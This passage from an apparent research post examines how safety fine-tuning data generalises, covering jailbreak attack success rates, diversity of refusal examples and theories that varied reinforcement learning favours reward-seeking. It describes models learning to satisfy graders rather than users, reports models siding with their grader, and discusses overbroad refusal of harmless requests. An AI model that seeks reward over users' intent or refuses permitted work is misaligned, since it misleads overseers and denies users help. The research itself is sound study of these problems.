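| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Spreading the examples helped at every size, but the advantage shrank from 0.16 to 0.04 as the dataset grew, perhaps because a large random sample already includes most categories. Over this range, the number of examples mattered more than whether they were spread. On SALAD-Bench, a separate set of harmful prompts, 150 spread examples cut attack success to 23.4%, compared with 27.4% for random ones. Results also varied more with random samples, by 3.7 points against 1.1, which gives a developer who trains only once another reason to avoid random selection.

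These differences are small enough for the details of training and testing to matter. Fraser and colleagues evaluated 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets. Safety scores shifted, often substantially, with the random seed, the number of passes through the data and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. A gap of 0.04 from one run at one temperature would be weak evidence of a difference between the datasets.

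*DataRx* (2026) found that mixing randomly chosen safety data into task training gave highly inconsistent protection. More varied data is not reliably safer either. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning data from one language model with data from several. Some Llama models trained on several sources were less harmful when the data came from small models, but with data from medium or large models, using several sources led to significantly more harmful replies to jailbreak prompts. These were not safety examples, and text can vary in vocabulary and style without adding information about when to refuse.

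Variety seems to help more when the examples come from a model's own failures. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled many replies from a model and used the harmful ones as examples of what to avoid. Attacks on the original model succeeded 75% of the time. Training on failures found by ordinary sampling reduced this to 36%, and training on a wider range of failures found by another method reduced it to 24%. But a third method, also designed for diversity, reduced it only to 41%. Different wordings of one failure may have nearly the same gradient and so add little coverage.

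### Strategies that work everywhere

Varied training can also change which kind of solution a model learns. The clearest theory of this concerns reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across different tasks and settings, such as seeking reward.

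Training in varied environments favors general strategies over those that work in only one environment. Suppose training has 20 steps, and each step strengthens whatever strategy earned the reward. With one environment, a strategy that works only there can receive all 20 steps, so a general strategy has no advantage. With ten environments of two steps each, the narrow strategy receives only two steps, while a general strategy receives two from each environment. If half of the general strategy's gain in one environment carries over to the others, its total strength in any one of them is 2 + 18 × ½ = 11 steps, compared with 2 for the narrow strategy.

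*Physics of RL* gives a more detailed version in a toy model. It classifies each attempt at a task by whether the model reasons about how to obtain reward. Both kinds of attempt can improve with practice, at different speeds, and some of the improvement transfers to other environments. If reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills, a sufficient variety of environments makes it dominant, even if it starts very rare.

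Training can select a strategy other than the intended one. A model that tries to do what users want and a model that tries to satisfy the grader can both earn full reward in every training environment, and adding more environments of this kind cannot distinguish them. The two models can behave differently only where the grader is mistaken or absent, and training may include no such cases. *Physics of RL* notes that a reward-seeking model might behave well even in those cases.

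The toy model makes the strong assumptions that reward-seeking is a single trait, that the extra reasoning has no disadvantage, and that getting better at a task by one route does not help with the other. A reader of the post points out that arithmetic transfers well between environments even though it is not reward-seeking. The theory supports a general claim about broad strategies better than it supports a specific claim about reward.

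Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models sided more with their grader as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This type of training therefore does not always increase reward-seeking.

Good traits can generalize in a similar way. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. GPT-OSS-20B improved in domains left out of training and on other alignment tests, and became harder to corrupt with prompts that assign it a bad persona. This reproduced an earlier OpenAI result. But the effects were much weaker in two other models, possibly because they had less room to improve or needed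 better data.

Supervised training on refusals has no grader, so the theory applies to it only by analogy. Refusal examples on many topics make a rule about one topic less useful, but "refuse whatever sounds dangerous" still fits all of them. One example of answering a harmless request that sounds dangerous rules it out. When a broad but mistaken rule agrees with the intended one on every example, a developer needs examples on which the two disagree, because more varied examples that fit both rules will not help.

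### Broad knowledge or familiar tests

Small safety datasets could do so well for two reasons. The model may already recognise many kinds of harm, so a few examples are enough to connect that recognition to refusal. Or the datasets may look sufficient because the tests resemble them. Removing duplicates between training and test sets does not settle which explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues made sure that none of their 256 candidate examples appeared in the tests, but the examples and the tests both consisted of direct harmful requests.

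*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model in which this kind of generalisation depends on how freely an agent's preferences can change. A principal trains an agent to act in a prescribed way in some situations. In all others, the agent acts on its own bias, which it revises in response to the training while giving some weight to its original preferences. If any bias is possible, training in one situation has no value for the others. Generalisation therefore requires some restriction on the agent's possible biases. For a language model, pretraining may supply this restriction by linking many kinds of harm to common features.

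They also find that the principal should over-correct, by prescribing behaviour more extreme than it wants. When it can train only a small share of situations, it does almost as well by choosing them for their own importance and ignoring generalisation, but it must still over-correct. In the three-weight model, if the harmful English request has a target of 2 instead of 1 and the harmless one stays at 0, training ends at (2, 0, −1). The harmful request in the other language then scores 1 instead of 0, although its coverage is still one half. If the dataset contained only refusals, however, doubling the target would also double the harmless lookalike's score, from 0.75 to 1.5.

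The gains on WildJailbreak support the first explanation, since the prompts were harder and different in form. The sixfold difference in unsafe replies between the harder and the direct tests supports the second. The explanations can both be partly right, because a model can recognise harm without refusing, and its refusals may not carry over to unfamiliar phrasings and languages. A broad representation of harm inside a model is therefore not enough to show that a small dataset suffices, because the safety update must also make the model use that representation when a request takes a new form.

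A direct experiment would train one model on safety data that leaves out one form of request, such as requests in a particular language, and a second model on the same number of examples, including some in that form. Researchers would then test both models on new requests in that form. If the first explanation is correct, the two should refuse almost equally often. A large gap would mean that the original dataset did not cover that form. The experiment should include a model with little earlier safety training, because otherwise a small gap could reflect refusals learned from much larger datasets.

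Measuring coverage would help explain why a fine-tuned model refuses some requests and replies unsafely to others. With a single refusal score, the measurement requires only one gradient per request, and researchers can compress these gradients before comparing them. If the model refuses unfamiliar requests with high coverage, the safety examples probably affect its responses through shared features. If it refuses requests with low coverage, earlier training is the likelier cause. If unsafe replies are concentrated among requests with low coverage, more examples of those kinds of requests should help. Unsafe replies to requests with high coverage would suggest that the data teach the wrong distinction, or that the linearised model does not describe the training run.

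The test also needs a harmless counterpart for each form of harmful request. Otherwise a model that refuses everything in an unfamiliar language would appear to have generalised perfectly.
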